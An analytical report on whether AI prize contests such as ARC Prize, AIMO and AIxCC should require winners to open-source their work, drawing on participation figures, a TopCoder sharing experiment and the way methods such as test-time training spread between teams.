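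To attract commercial security companies, for which secrecy can be valuable, DARPA offered much larger prizes in AIxCC. Assuming equal chances in the final, each of the seven finalists could expect about $3.2 million for publishing its two systems, made up of the $2 million semifinal prize and a seventh of the $8.5 million still to be won. The exemption for earlier work also reduced S. None of the seven withdrew, but few were likely to refuse this much money, so their acceptance is weak evidence of how they would have responded to an ARC-sized prize.

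### Requiring open models from the start

The K Prize applies its open-source condition at entry rather than at acceptance. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, launched it in December 2024 and offered $1 million for the first open-source model to resolve more than 90% of real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub. The organisers collected the test problems after entries had closed so that models could not have seen them in training. As in the ARC Prize, entries ran offline on limited hardware.

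A closed model cannot win such a contest, whatever its owner decides afterwards. Excluding closed models largely removes the problem of winners refusing the prize, because the model, the most valuable part of an entry, is usually public before the contest begins. The team's own contribution might be a set of prompts and a program for choosing among possible repairs. Keeping that work secret is worth less to the team than keeping a new model secret would be, so a smaller prize is enough to persuade them to release it.

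The rule weakens the field of entrants. The best entry in the first round, whose results came out in July 2025, solved 7.5% of the problems and earned $50,000. Konwinski acknowledged that the scores would have been different if the large laboratories had entered with their biggest models, and said that favouring smaller, open models was part of the point. But commercial systems were then scoring far higher on older coding tests, and much of that gap may have come from the fresh problems and the hardware limits rather than the open-model condition.

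AIMO's "fully open" contest of 2026 narrows the field further, because it also excludes teams that are willing to publish all their own work but built on a model whose training data are private.

### Companies that stayed away

No company appears to have said publicly that it stayed out of one of these contests because of the release requirement. The closest statement is a remark about well-funded start-ups from ARC Prize, the organiser, and the only example it named, MindsAI, had entered the contest.

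The absence of the large AI laboratories from the ARC Prize does not show how much the release requirement matters to them. To compete, a laboratory would have to put its model's weights on Kaggle's machines, and the model would have to fit on hardware far smaller than the laboratory normally uses. These conditions would probably keep the largest commercial models out even if winners could keep everything secret.

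AI companies can also get a score to advertise without entering the contest. ARC Prize runs a separate open leaderboard for commercial systems, where a company doesn't have to publish anything. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores with their own models in 2025. The rule therefore affects which leaderboard such a company chooses more than whether it works on the puzzles. This arrangement is reasonable for ARC Prize, which can measure closed systems and keep its money for open ones, but the best methods may remain private.

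### What the participation figures can show

The ARC Prize tightened its rule in 2025 by requiring teams to publish first. The number of teams rose slightly, from 1,430 in 2024 to 1,455 in 2025, while entries fell from 17,789 to 15,154, or from about 12 per team to about 10. Submissions to the separate paper prize nearly doubled, from 47 to 90.

In 2026, 3,543 teams entered the ARC-AGI-2 contest and 4,923 entered the ARC-AGI-3 contest. The commonly quoted total of 8,466 counts teams that entered both, such as Fields Model and Tufa Labs, twice, so the number of different teams is between 4,923 and 8,464. The ARC-AGI-2 figure is better for comparison with the year before, and it is about 2.4 times the 2025 figure.

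AIMO also grew, from more than 1,000 teams in the first progress prize to more than 2,200 in the second, according to Kaggle. The AIxCC semifinal had far fewer teams, either 39 or 42 depending on the account, as one would expect from the amount of engineering involved.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the release requirement. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the organisers replaced the puzzles with harder ones, doubled the available computing power and raised the Grand Prize by $100,000 in the same year that they tightened the rule. The contest also lasted more than seven months, up from about five. Harder puzzles may have discouraged some teams while the other changes attracted more. The stricter rule could therefore have had a moderate effect in either direction without showing in the total. The 2026 competition offered much more money and added a new contest based on games.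 AI coding tools had also improved so much that a person with little experience could put together an entry in an afternoon.

Even if nothing else had changed, the total number of entrants would be a poor measure of the rule's effect, because the rule affects only teams with a realistic chance of a prize, and nearly all entrants have none. If all seven start-ups that ARC Prize knew about in 2024 had stayed away because of the rule, the total would have fallen by half of one per cent, but the contest might have lost several of its strongest entries.

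The list of winners also can't show whether the rule changes who enters or accepts the prize. All the winning solutions of 2026 are open source, but that would be true in any year because teams must publish to win. A more useful record would list the top twenty teams on the last day of the contest, which of them published, and the reasons the others gave for not publishing. ARC Prize published something close to this in 2024, when it named MindsAI and its score beside the winners.

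Organisers could ask each team at registration to state, in confidence, the smallest prize for which it would publish its entry. Some teams might name a high figure in the hope of raising the prize, but the answers would still give organisers a rough idea of how many teams fall between the student who would publish for nothing and the start-up that would refuse $700,000. A sponsor with two similar tasks could also run one contest with the requirement and one without, offer the same prize in each, and compare the strongest entries. The sponsor would have to pay for a second prize, and the winner of the contest without the requirement might keep its method secret.

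## Sharing during the contest or only at the end

Contest winners usually publish after entries close. Even the ARC Prize teams that must publish before they see their final scores do so after the deadline, too late for a rival to copy them and win. If teams published halfway through, everyone could spend the remaining months improving the best method so far, and fewer teams would waste time on problems that others had already solved. But a rival could overtake the leading team by adding one improvement to its code. A team that expects this has less reason to put money and effort into a good early entry.

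The best final score in the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize track made up of small video games, earned $40,000. Suppose a team has a 60% chance of finishing first if it keeps its code secret and a 30% chance if it publishes at the midpoint. Publishing then costs it (0.6 − 0.3) × $40,000 = $12,000 in expected prize money. If the organisers require early publication and offer nothing in return, the team can avoid this loss by holding back its best idea until the last week or by not entering.

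### An experiment with 733 programmers

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *Open disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested this trade-off on TopCoder, a platform for programming contests. They recruited 733 members from 69 countries, 44% of them professionals and the rest students, for a two-week contest with $6,000 in prizes. The task, which came from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program that identified the gene segments in each of 100,000 genetic sequences. The score combined accuracy with speed. Only the platform could score a program, so contestants improved their work by submitting it, checking the score and revising.

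The researchers ranked the contestants by their record in earlier contests, split the ranking into consecutive sets of three, and randomly assigned one contestant from each set to each of three groups. Contestants competed only within their own group and did not know that the other groups had different rules.

- In the closed group ("final disclosure"), contestants saw each other's scores but not each other's code, and anyone who discussed the problem with a competitor faced disqualification.
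- In the open group ("intermediate disclosure"), everyone could read the full code of every submission as soon as its author submitted it.
- The mixed group followed the closed rules for the first week and the open rules for the second, when its members could also read everything from the first week.

In the closed group, the top five shared $1,000 at the end of each week, with $500 for first place. The open group had the same budget, but only half of it went to the top five, so first place earned $250. The other half went to the people whose earlier code the top five had used. Each contestant listed the submissions they had drawn on and estimated how much of their program came from each. Giving credit did not reduce a contestant's own prize.

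| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| **Members who submitted a program** | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| **Submissions** | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| **Different approaches tried** | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| **Best score** | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| **90th percentile score** | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| **Median score** | 13 | 24 | 11 |

In the open group, 14% of members submitted a program, compared with 19% in the closed group. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 11% of the time, although Boudreau and Lakhani report that the difference becomes clearer when they control for skill. The evidence on effort is stronger. In a survey that 60% of entrants answered, those in the open group reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with 14.1 in the closed group. Entrants in the open group also made an average of 3.0 submissions, compared with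 6.9 in the closed group. The gap in submissions probably exaggerates the drop in effort, because contestants in the open group gave code away with every submission and could learn what worked by reading other people's.

In the open group, 30 of the 33 entrants opened other people's submissions, about 34 each. Another 46 members read code but never submitted any. Some were probably just curious, while others may have given up after seeing how good the competition was.

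The lower effort may not be entirely due to sharing, because the researchers also divided the prize money differently in the open and closed groups. A contestant who expected to finish first, and did not expect others to credit the code, could expect half as much prize money in the open group. A fourth group with open code and the closed group's prizes would have helped separate the two effects.

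To measure variety, three experts read all 654 submissions and recorded which of ten basic techniques each one used. Each distinct combination counted as an approach. The open group tried 30% fewer approaches than the closed group, but it also made less than a third as many submissions, so it would probably have tried fewer even without copying. The clustering of submissions is better evidence of imitation. The chance that two randomly chosen submissions used the same approach was about 15% in the open group and 10% in the closed group.

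The open group still produced the best program by a wide margin. Its leading contestants' scores climbed together, each staying close to the best score so far, while scores in the closed group rose and fell independently. Sharing raised the highest scores but not the middle ones. Every submission in the open group also used one of the better approaches, judged by the highest score anyone in the experiment had reached with it. This measure is partly circular, because contestants who copy and improve a program raise the highest score for its approach.

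The experiment's main weakness is that each set of rules had only one trial. Members of the open group influenced each other, so their results are a single observation of how such a group behaves. If an early leader had chosen a poor approach, the others might have followed. The mixed group's results are somewhat reassuring, because they fell between those of the other two groups on participation, submissions, approaches and best score. Boudreau and Lakhani caution that the open group's better performance is not a general finding, and they put more weight on the trade-off between effort and reuse.

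### How far the result applies to AI contests

AI contests resemble this one in that a computer scores the entries, teams improve them in small steps, and a few prizes go to the top of the ranking. But programmers who sign up for two weeks of work and a first prize of $500 seldom have a business that depends on their entry. A start-up has far more to lose by publishing, so the experiment may understate how many strong entrants a compulsory sharing rule would drive away.

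The effort needed to copy an entry also varies more in AI contests. On TopCoder, anyone could read a rival's program and run a changed version within minutes. Copying an AI entry that relies on a model its author trained is that easy only if the author publishes the weights as well as the code.

Early sharing is riskier when nobody knows which approach is best. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that it can lock everyone into an inferior approach, and suggest using it where people already understand the best approach and gain most from reusing each other's work. Researchers had worked on matching genetic sequences for decades, so contestants could combine familiar techniques. When the ARC-AGI-3 contest opened in March 2026, it was much less clear what kind of program would do well.

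Their mixed group may be the most useful model for a long AI contest. It had almost as many entrants and approaches as the closed group, and a better top score. The difference between 83 and 71 could be luck, but it makes sense to let teams explore separately at first and pool their results later.

### The ARC-AGI-3 milestone prizes

ARC Prize made sharing during its 2026 contest voluntary. It set two milestones, on 30 June and 30 September, and only teams that had open-sourced their solutions by those dates could win the milestone prizes. At each milestone, the top three teams received $25,000, $10,000 and $2,500, or $37,500 in total. Teams that didn't want to share their work could skip both milestones and still compete for the final prizes, for which entries closed on 2 November.

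The team in the earlier example, which would lose $12,000 by publishing, should publish if it expects to win the $25,000 prize but not if it expects the $10,000 one. For the third prize, publishing is worthwhile only if it lowers the team's chance of winning the final $40,000 by less than 6.25 percentage points. For a team with a realistic chance at the $700,000 Grand Prize, which required a perfect score, lowering that chance by four percentage points would cost $28,000, more than any milestone prize.

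Tufa Labs won the first round in June, and its $25,000, with "The Duck", a program in which a language model plays each game by writing and running Python code. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that The Duck scored 1.21 out of 100 on the hidden games and that the runner-up, Reki, scored 0.87. Scores can be this low because the formula heavily penalises wasted moves. An agent that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for a level, and one that fails the level gets nothing. Sharing a program at that stage gives away fairly little, since its developers will probably have to replace much of it before the contest ends.

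ARC Prize published the three winning programs with explanations and told newcomers that the fastest way to start was to copy a template or one of these entries. The second and third entries were already similar, since both were built from the organisers' template, showed a model pictures of the game and asked it for its next moves.

Other teams did use the code. Lencevicius (2026) reports in *When the harness decides success* that all three winners of the September round built on the Duck's harness, the software that feeds information to the model and carries out its moves. ARC teams had reused published work before, as NVARC did in 2025, but the milestones shortened the delay from a year to three months. They may also have reduced variety, since the top three in June had included two quite different designs. Such a narrowing would resemble the convergence in the TopCoder experiment, though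 the top three may not be typical of the thousands of other teams.

Copying the Duck gave teams a working program, but improving it was harder. Lencevicius describes a competitor who added features to a Duck-based program one at a time and found that almost none raised the score beyond the normal variation between runs. Another competitor checked the code and reported that the Duck was set to keep the model's earlier reasoning, but that this reasoning never reached the model on later turns. Teams that copied the program would have inherited the fault unless they noticed it or read the report. Both findings could save other teams time, but neither competitor had won a milestone prize for this work, so a rule requiring only winners to publish would not have covered them.

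Banwait started instead from another open-source harness, Prime Agent. Early versions scored no more than 0.27. After adding code that turns each game screen into a list of objects and their spatial relations, Banwait reached 16.53, nearly fourteen times the Duck's score in June. Some of that gain may have come from a newer language model, and the Duck's successors had also improved by then. Still, independent work was worthwhile even though a leading entry was already public.

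Early publication also doesn't seem to have hurt Tufa Labs, which still won the contest in December with 72.56%. Its June code was evidently a small part of what it needed to win, and the team had four more months to improve on it. We can't tell from one winner whether early publication is generally safe, because a team that published in June and then lost to teams that copied it would attract much less attention.

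ARC Prize's terms include no extra payment for code that other teams reuse. If it had divided the September prizes as in the TopCoder experiment, half of the $37,500, or $18,750, would have gone to authors whose earlier work the winners had used. That would partly protect a team from imitators, because it would earn money when they did well. But with sums this large, the organisers could not rely on contestants' own estimates, because friends could agree to credit each other.

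### The Vesuvius Challenge

The Vesuvius Challenge, launched in March 2023, offered prizes for using X-ray scans and machine learning to read papyrus scrolls that the eruption of Vesuvius carbonised in AD 79. The main prize was $700,000 for reading four passages by the end of 2023. A prize that large gives people a reason to keep discoveries to themselves, so the organisers also awarded smaller progress prizes during the contest for open-source work, including tools and partial results.

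The breakthrough came from several people using each other's work. Casey Handmer noticed a faint texture like cracked mud where there was ink, described it publicly and received $10,000. Luke Farritor, a student, trained a model to find more of this texture and won $40,000 in October 2023 for the first readable letters. Youssef Nader won $10,000 for finding letters in the same area by a different method. Farritor and Nader then joined Julian Schilliger, who had won progress prizes for software that traces the rolled-up layers of a scroll, and they won the $700,000 prize.

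Under ARC Prize's milestone rules, Handmer and Schilliger might have earned nothing for these contributions, because a texture or a tracing tool is not a complete entry with a score. The progress prizes also showed contestants who was good at what, which probably made it easier to find partners. When rivals merge, someone with a good idea can share in the final prize instead of losing it to an imitator. However, the organisers have to judge how useful each contribution is, whereas a leaderboard can rank complete programs automatically. We also can't know how much people would have shared without the progress prizes.

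### Public notebooks and late copies

Kaggle lets contestants share code during a contest, as long as they share it with everyone. They can post a "notebook", a page of runnable code with explanations, and other users can copy it and submit the result. Authors earn reputation, and Kaggle awards medals for notebooks that other users vote for. Beginners get a working entry to learn from, and experienced teams can see which ideas have already failed.

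Contestants regularly complain about people who copy a strong notebook shortly before the deadline. In a large contest, the top 10% of teams receive at least a bronze medal. Suppose 1,500 teams enter, so 150 get medals, and one team is in 130th place after months of work. A week before the end, somebody posts a notebook that scores slightly higher, and 200 lower-ranked teams submit it. The team drops to about 330th and loses its medal, although its program is as good as before.

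Copying rarely decides who wins the money, because the best teams usually keep their strongest work private until the deadline. It can matter when scores depend heavily on luck, as they did in the third AIMO progress prize, because many teams may run the same program and one of them could outscore its author by chance. Organisers could ban new public notebooks in the last two weeks, which would leave teams time to learn from earlier ones and make last-minute copying less rewarding.

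### Why AIxCC kept teams apart

DARPA's March 2024 rules for AIxCC, by contrast, banned teams from collaborating or sharing their technical approaches and solutions with each other, with disqualification as the penalty. Nobody could belong to two teams, and teams could not share a sponsor. DARPA instead gave all teams the same practice material. It scheduled sample challenges for release between April and June 2024, and from 30 May to 8 July teams could submit their systems to see whether they solved these challenges, without showing rivals their code.

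The ban suited a programme that was paying for seven separate systems. If the finalists had read each other's code after the semifinal, several might have rebuilt their systems around the leader's, and a weakness in that design would have affected them all. The ban also made it harder for finalists to collude, for example by pooling their work and agreeing to split the $8.5 million in final prizes.

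The drawback was that, over a year, seven teams probably solved many of the same routine problems separately, such as compiling unfamiliar software or keeping within a budget for model calls. DARPA could have bought the code for these tasks from the teams after the semifinal and given it to all the finalists, while keeping each team's methods for finding and repairing vulnerabilities secret until the end.

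## How winning methods spread from the ARC Prize and AIMO

Ideas often spread through interviews and blog posts without a release requirement, so the value of such a requirement depends on how much later teams needed the published code or weights. The ARC Prize winners of 2024 and 2025 both relied on test-time training, although the team that introduced the method to the ARC puzzles kept its code private until 2025.

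### How test-time training works

Test-time training retrains a language model briefly on each new puzzle, and the program restores the original weights before the next one.

A puzzle contains very little to train on. Suppose it has three complete pairs of grids and a fourth pair whose output is missing. The program hides the output of one complete pair and trains the model to predict it from the other two. Hiding each pair in turn gives three exercises. The program can also rotate or mirror all the grids in an exercise together, because the transformed grids still follow a consistent rule. This gives eight versions of each exercise. With ten recolourings of every version, the three pairs yield 3 × 8 × 10 = 240 exercises.

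Retraining all the weights would take too long, so teams use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Let W be one of the model's tables of weights, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The program leaves W alone and adds the product of two narrow tables:

W′ = W + BA

Here B has 4,096 rows and 256 columns, and A has 256 rows and 4,096 columns. The program trains only B and A, which together hold about 2.1 million numbers, an eighth of the 16.8 million in W. It discards B and A to restore the original model. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that NVARC, the 2025 winner, used this width of 256.

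The retrained model then writes an answer one cell at a time. The ARChitects' 2024 program explores several possible answers and abandons any partial grid whose probability falls below a cut-off. If the cut-off is 10%, at most ten complete answers can survive, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. The program then rotates and mirrors the puzzle and calculates the probability of each surviving answer in each version.

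Suppose the model gives answer X a probability of 60% in the original puzzle but 5% in the mirrored one, and gives answer Y 30% in both. Averaging the probabilities favours X, by 32.5% to 30%, while multiplying them favours Y, by 9% to 3%. The ARChitects multiplied because they reasoned that a correct answer should look plausible in every version of the puzzle.

Somebody who had only heard of test-time training would have to work out this step on their own, as well as the number of training steps, the learning rate and a compact way to write a coloured grid as text. In the 2025 and 2026 contests, the program also had to solve 240 puzzles in twelve hours on four graphics processors, or twelve processor-minutes per puzzle, including the retraining. Published code shows one set of choices that works within this limit.

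### From MindsAI to NVARC

Researchers in image recognition were using the term "test-time training" by 2020. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI applied the idea to ARC puzzles in 2023 and discussed it publicly, but did not release their program. During the 2024 contest, other teams wrote their own versions. The ARChitects came within two percentage points of MindsAI's score without its code, so keeping the program private protected the method for about a year at most.

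Test-time training alone didn't guarantee a good result, however. Guillermo Barbadillo also used it in 2024 and scored 40%, against the ARChitects' 53.5%. Part of that gap probably came from the underlying models, since the ARChitects' model had 8 billion parameters and Barbadillo's was much smaller. The rest came from details that are hard to pick up from an interview.

The ARChitects had to publish those details to collect their prize. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, NVARC built on their entry the following year and improved it with many artificial puzzles. NVARC reused the published method but not the trained weights. The ARChitects had started from a model that NVIDIA derived from a Mistral model, whereas NVARC trained Alibaba's Qwen3 on 3.26 million examples, many of them variations of the same puzzles.

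NVIDIA says the NVARC team generated the puzzles with a series of increasingly strong open-weight models. The team also used NeMo Skills, an NVIDIA toolkit for producing training data. Another NVIDIA team, named after the toolkit, won the second AIMO progress prize in April 2025. Ivan Sorokin was on both winning teams. Some of NVARC's knowledge therefore reached the ARC Prize through Sorokin and NeMo Skills, and probably would have without either contest's release requirement.

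ARC Prize (2025) describes NVARC's final entry as a combination of an improved ARChitects-style model and components based on the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM is a network with only 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer, and by itself it solves about 8% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published it in October 2025, less than a month before the contest closed, and won the $50,000 first prize for papers after NVARC had already used it. TRM appeared in a winning entry within weeks, compared with a year for the ARChitects' method, because she published it while other teams could still use it in the contest.

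The ARChitects took a bigger risk in 2025. They write that they kept their earlier data pipeline but replaced the language model with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that fills in all the cells of a grid and then revises them. They finished behind NVARC, which had refined their old design. MindsAI released its own pipeline that year and came third, with about half of NVARC's score. By then, other teams were building on the ARChitects' version of test-time training, even though MindsAI had started earlier and scored higher in 2024. A team that keeps a method secret may lose influence over how the field develops.

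### What people did with NVARC's weights

NVARC released a trained model as well as code, so in 2026 anyone could start from the previous year's best entry. Nguyen and Trinh tested how much further they could improve it, with 189 full-length runs on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles, the hidden set used for the public leaderboard.

The released model averaged 28.96%. NVARC's lower winning score of 24.03% came from the separate private set. Nguyen and Trinh trained the model further on 1,920 records of real puzzles, which raised the average to 31.72%. Better scheduling across the four processors raised it to 33.06%. Two runs of the same program typically differed by about two points, so a four-point gain averaged over five runs is unlikely to be luck.

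They had less success with artificial puzzles. They wrote 12,000 distinct rules as small programs, checked that each behaved differently from the others, and generated 95,993 puzzles from them. A model trained on the real records plus all of these puzzles scored 28.61%, no better than the average score of the model they had downloaded. The downloaded model may already have learned most of what it could from this kind of data when it was trained on NVARC's own artificial puzzles. Anyone planning a similar generator can now read that result before spending weeks on it. A release rule that covers only winners would not have made the result public.

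Case and Danger combined the same release with their own solver, which uses no neural network. Their solver needs about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle and gets through all 240 in under five minutes on the contest's hardware, which left nearly the whole twelve hours for NVARC's program. The combination scored 31.53%, and Case and Danger conclude that the two approaches work better together than either does alone. The evidence for this is weak, because if single runs of NVARC's released model vary around 28.96%, as Nguyen and Trinh found, about one in eleven would score 31.53% or more alone. Several repeated runs of the combined solver would show whether it does better.

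Nguyen and Trinh made their largest gain by replacing NVARC's model with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a newer open-weight model from Alibaba with 125 billion parameters. Their best run scored 56.67%. To fit the model on the contest's machines, they removed the parts of the network that contributed least to solving puzzles. NVARC's model, released a year earlier, was a useful baseline, but a general-purpose model from outside the contest was a better starting point.

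| Date | Work | What it reused | Form of reuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The ARChitects | Test-time training | Idea | 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| November 2025 | NVARC | The ARChitects' entry and TRM | Published methods, newly trained models | 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 (private) |
| 2026 | Case and Danger | NVARC's solver | Complete solver | 31.53% on ARC-AGI-2 (leaderboard) |
| November 2026 | Nguyen and Trinh | NVARC's model | Weights, trained further | 33.06% on ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private, average) |
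| November 2026 | Banwait | Prime Agent | Code, later extended | 16.53% on ARC-AGI-3 |

### The winners of December 2026

Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, nearly four times NVARC's score. Faisal's ARC Prize report says that all the winning solutions are open source and run offline, but it does not identify which earlier work they used. NVARC's weights are unlikely to explain much of the improvement, since months of further training had added only a few points. Under ARC Prize's rules, any language model in Chen's system must have been publicly downloadable.

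Four teams passed 85% in the same year, after none had passed 25% the year before. Something available to all of them, such as stronger open-weight models or a good public notebook, explains this jump better than one team's secret trick, though the four teams may also have arrived at similar ideas separately.

The history of the ARC-AGI-3 winner is easier to follow. Tufa Labs, which MindsAI had joined, won the small preview contest in August 2025 with a program called StochasticGoose. ARC Prize names Dries Smit as its lead developer and Jack Cole as its adviser, and links to the code. StochasticGoose used a small neural network to learn which actions changed the screen. The team won a milestone prize in June 2026 with The Duck, which instead had a language model write Python. ARC Prize calls The Duck a "spiritual successor" to StochasticGoose, which suggests that the team carried over its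 experience more than its code. Tufa Labs then won the main contest in December with a score of 72.56%.

The Duck's developers reported that most of their gains came from better base models and from showing the model pictures as well as text, and that hand-built tools hurt performance. Banwait argues nearly the opposite, and credits the program that describes the screen in Sarbloh, the agent that scored 16.53. This program states measurable facts, such as which areas connect, separately from guesses about what an object does. The score rose from 3 to 25 on a 28-point test of how much of the relevant information a description contained.

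The descriptions had a much smaller effect on actual play. On the 25 public games, Sarbloh's efficiency score was 59.4% without them and 63.5% with them, and even without them it completed 143 of 183 levels. Sarbloh also ran on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, while The Duck used the older, smaller Qwen 3.6 27B. The newer model may account for much of the difference between Sarbloh's score and The Duck's, as The Duck's developers would have predicted.

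Banwait's starting point also shows that copied code can work poorly in a new setting. Banwait adapted Prime Agent, an open-source harness that had reached 95.5% on the public games with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and no time limit. On hidden games, with an open model running on one graphics processor, Banwait got almost nothing from it. The agent restarted levels more than 350 times across ten games and never completed one. The harness was the kind of code that ARC winners have to publish, but much of its value depended on a model that nobody could download.

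Copying worked much better for Poetiq, a company that published a program for improving an existing model's answers to ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The program raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, and Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5. Both are large commercial models, so these results do not show how well the program works with a much weaker one.

### AIMO's models and datasets

People mostly reused methods in the ARC Prize, while in AIMO they mostly reused data, partly because AIMO's rules required winners to publish it. Solved mathematical problems are also useful for training almost any reasoning model, whereas ARC's coloured-grid puzzles are useful mainly for solving more puzzles of the same kind.

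Numina, a non-profit that collects mathematical training data, won AIMO's first progress prize in 2024 by solving 29 of 50 problems. It started from DeepSeekMath, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Numina first trained it on about 860,000 problems with written solutions, then on about 70,000 whose solutions mixed reasoning with Python code. During the contest, its system generated many solutions to each problem, ran their code and chose the most common answer. OpenAI's GPT-4, a closed model, had generated the solutions containing code in Numina's open dataset.

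Other groups soon used Numina's dataset for purposes unrelated to the contest. In January 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used problems from it to train Sky-T1, a reasoning model, for less than $450. Another reasoning model, s1, was trained on the best 1,000 questions from a pool of about 59,000, just over half of which came from Numina's dataset. Neither project needed Numina's winning program. The most useful part of the release for them was the data, which the ARC Prize's licence clause doesn't mention.

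NemoSkills, the NVIDIA team that won the second progress prize in 2025, solved 34 of 50 harder problems. It trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and released its dataset, OpenMathReasoning, with about 540,000 problems, 3.2 million written solutions and another 1.7 million that use code. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, generated most of the reasoning. NVIDIA also published models in four sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, although it had entered only one.

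Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, later included the OpenMathReasoning dataset in the training data for SmolLM3, in July 2025. AIMO allowed SmolLM as one of three model families in its "fully open" contest of June 2026. An entrant who built on SmolLM3 would have benefited from the 2025 winner's data without downloading it.

By the third progress prize, teams could start with a much stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. A program that ran it unmodified averaged about 39 correct answers out of 50. Some teams, such as Nakago's, still added to what was public, but the largest improvement since the previous contest came from OpenAI, which was not competing for the prize.

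AIMO's 2026 Interpretability Challenge also gives safety researchers submitted models to study. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model reaches its answers by examining the calculations inside it. Outsiders need the model's weights to do this, because an ordinary commercial service returns only text. With the weights, they can record the activity inside the network, change part of it and see whether the answer changes.

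Contest models suit this work fairly well because mathematical answers are easy to check and many entries are retrained versions of the same public model. A researcher could compare gpt-oss-120b with a version that a team had trained on harder problems, and look for what the extra training changed. Organisers could instead share the models privately with selected researchers, but public weights let others check the findings.

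### Open entries and closed models

In 2025, AIMO's organisers compared open and closed models by giving o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3, the 50 problems behind the second contest's public leaderboard. It solved more than 40 at its lowest compute setting and 47 at its highest. The two leading contest entries solved about 35, even on much faster machines than Kaggle provides, though their makers had kept the models small to fit Kaggle's limits.

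The gap has since narrowed on olympiad problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* describes a gold-medal system for the 2026 olympiad with published weights and data, a year after OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard with private models. Closed models have meanwhile advanced to research mathematics. Faisal cites OpenAI's proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. An olympiad-style contest can no longer show how far behind open models are, because both open and closed models score near the top.

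Results on ARC's puzzles changed in a similar way. At the end of 2025, NVARC scored 24% at about $0.20 per puzzle. Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and Poetiq's program with Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at about $30. A year later, Chen's offline system scored above 90%.

On ARC-AGI-3, the comparison depends heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize tests every company's commercial models with the same standard harness, in which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%. When the companies' own adapters let the models keep more of their reasoning between moves, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. Tufa Labs' 72.56% is higher than the standard-harness score of GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest closed models, but well below that model's score with an adapter.

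The contest entry was probably far cheaper to run. In September 2026, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and cost about $26,000 to run, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A Kaggle entry had nine hours on one graphics processor, which would cost $18 to rent at an assumed $2 an hour. The two systems may have faced different hidden games, and Tufa Labs had months to fit its program to this one benchmark, while the standard harness has to work for every model. Still, a university group that wants to study game-playing agents can afford to run Tufa Labs' program many times.

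### What teams would have published anyway

The release requirement made a difference only where winners would otherwise have kept their work private, or released it later or less completely. It probably changed little for the two NVIDIA teams. NVIDIA had published two large sets of mathematical problems and solutions in 2024, before it won either contest, and in 2025 it released more models than AIMO required. Numina exists to publish such data, and it released an improved version of its dataset in 2025, well after receiving its prize.

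The prize may still have mattered to these teams. Without the contest, NVIDIA's researchers might never have trained a small model on coloured grids, whatever the company's policy on publishing. The open-source rule may also have affected what they published, because a company that releases a model for its own reasons seldom includes the exact program, settings and time limits of a contest run, which later teams need to reproduce the score.

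The rule probably had more influence on the ARChitects and MindsAI. The ARChitects held back a slightly better model in 2024, so they evidently saw some value in secrecy. As university researchers, they would probably have written a paper anyway, but perhaps with less code and too late for NVARC to use. If the rule led them to publish their entry even six months earlier, it also contributed to NVARC's win. MindsAI published only in the year it accepted a prize.

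Much of the other useful work came from people the rule did not bind. Jolicoeur-Martineau released TRM before winning anything. Nguyen and Trinh, Banwait, and Case and Danger all published without a top score. ARC Prize's paper award may have encouraged some of them, since it drew 708 submissions in 2026, up from 90 the year before. Paying anyone who writes a good explanation may therefore spread methods about as effectively as requiring code from a few winners, and it does not drive away teams that want to keep their code private.

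Winning teams have relied even more on companies that publish general-purpose models. The ARChitects started from a model by NVIDIA and Mistral, Numina from one by DeepSeek, and NemoSkills, NVARC and The Duck from models by Alibaba. Future entrants would lose more if Alibaba stopped releasing weights than if any one winner refused to publish.

Even so, a strong model doesn't solve the contest's problems by itself. When Nguyen and Trinh first ran Qwen3.8-27B within the time limit, it scored 26.81%, slightly below NVARC's much smaller model. They trained it on its own correct solutions, changed how the program divided its time among puzzles, and had the model check its answers by writing code. The score rose to 44.03%, about what ARC Prize had measured for the original model without a time limit. Most of the improvement came from changes to the program that runs the model. A release requirement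 makes this kind of work public, and a model's developer has little reason to do it for somebody else's contest.

A few entrants competed without a large base model. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is higher than the average score of NVARC's released model, which has roughly fifty times as many parameters. The network is about eleven times the size of TRM, which had shown a year earlier that very small networks could solve some of these puzzles.

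## What happened after AIxCC published its vulnerability-finding systems

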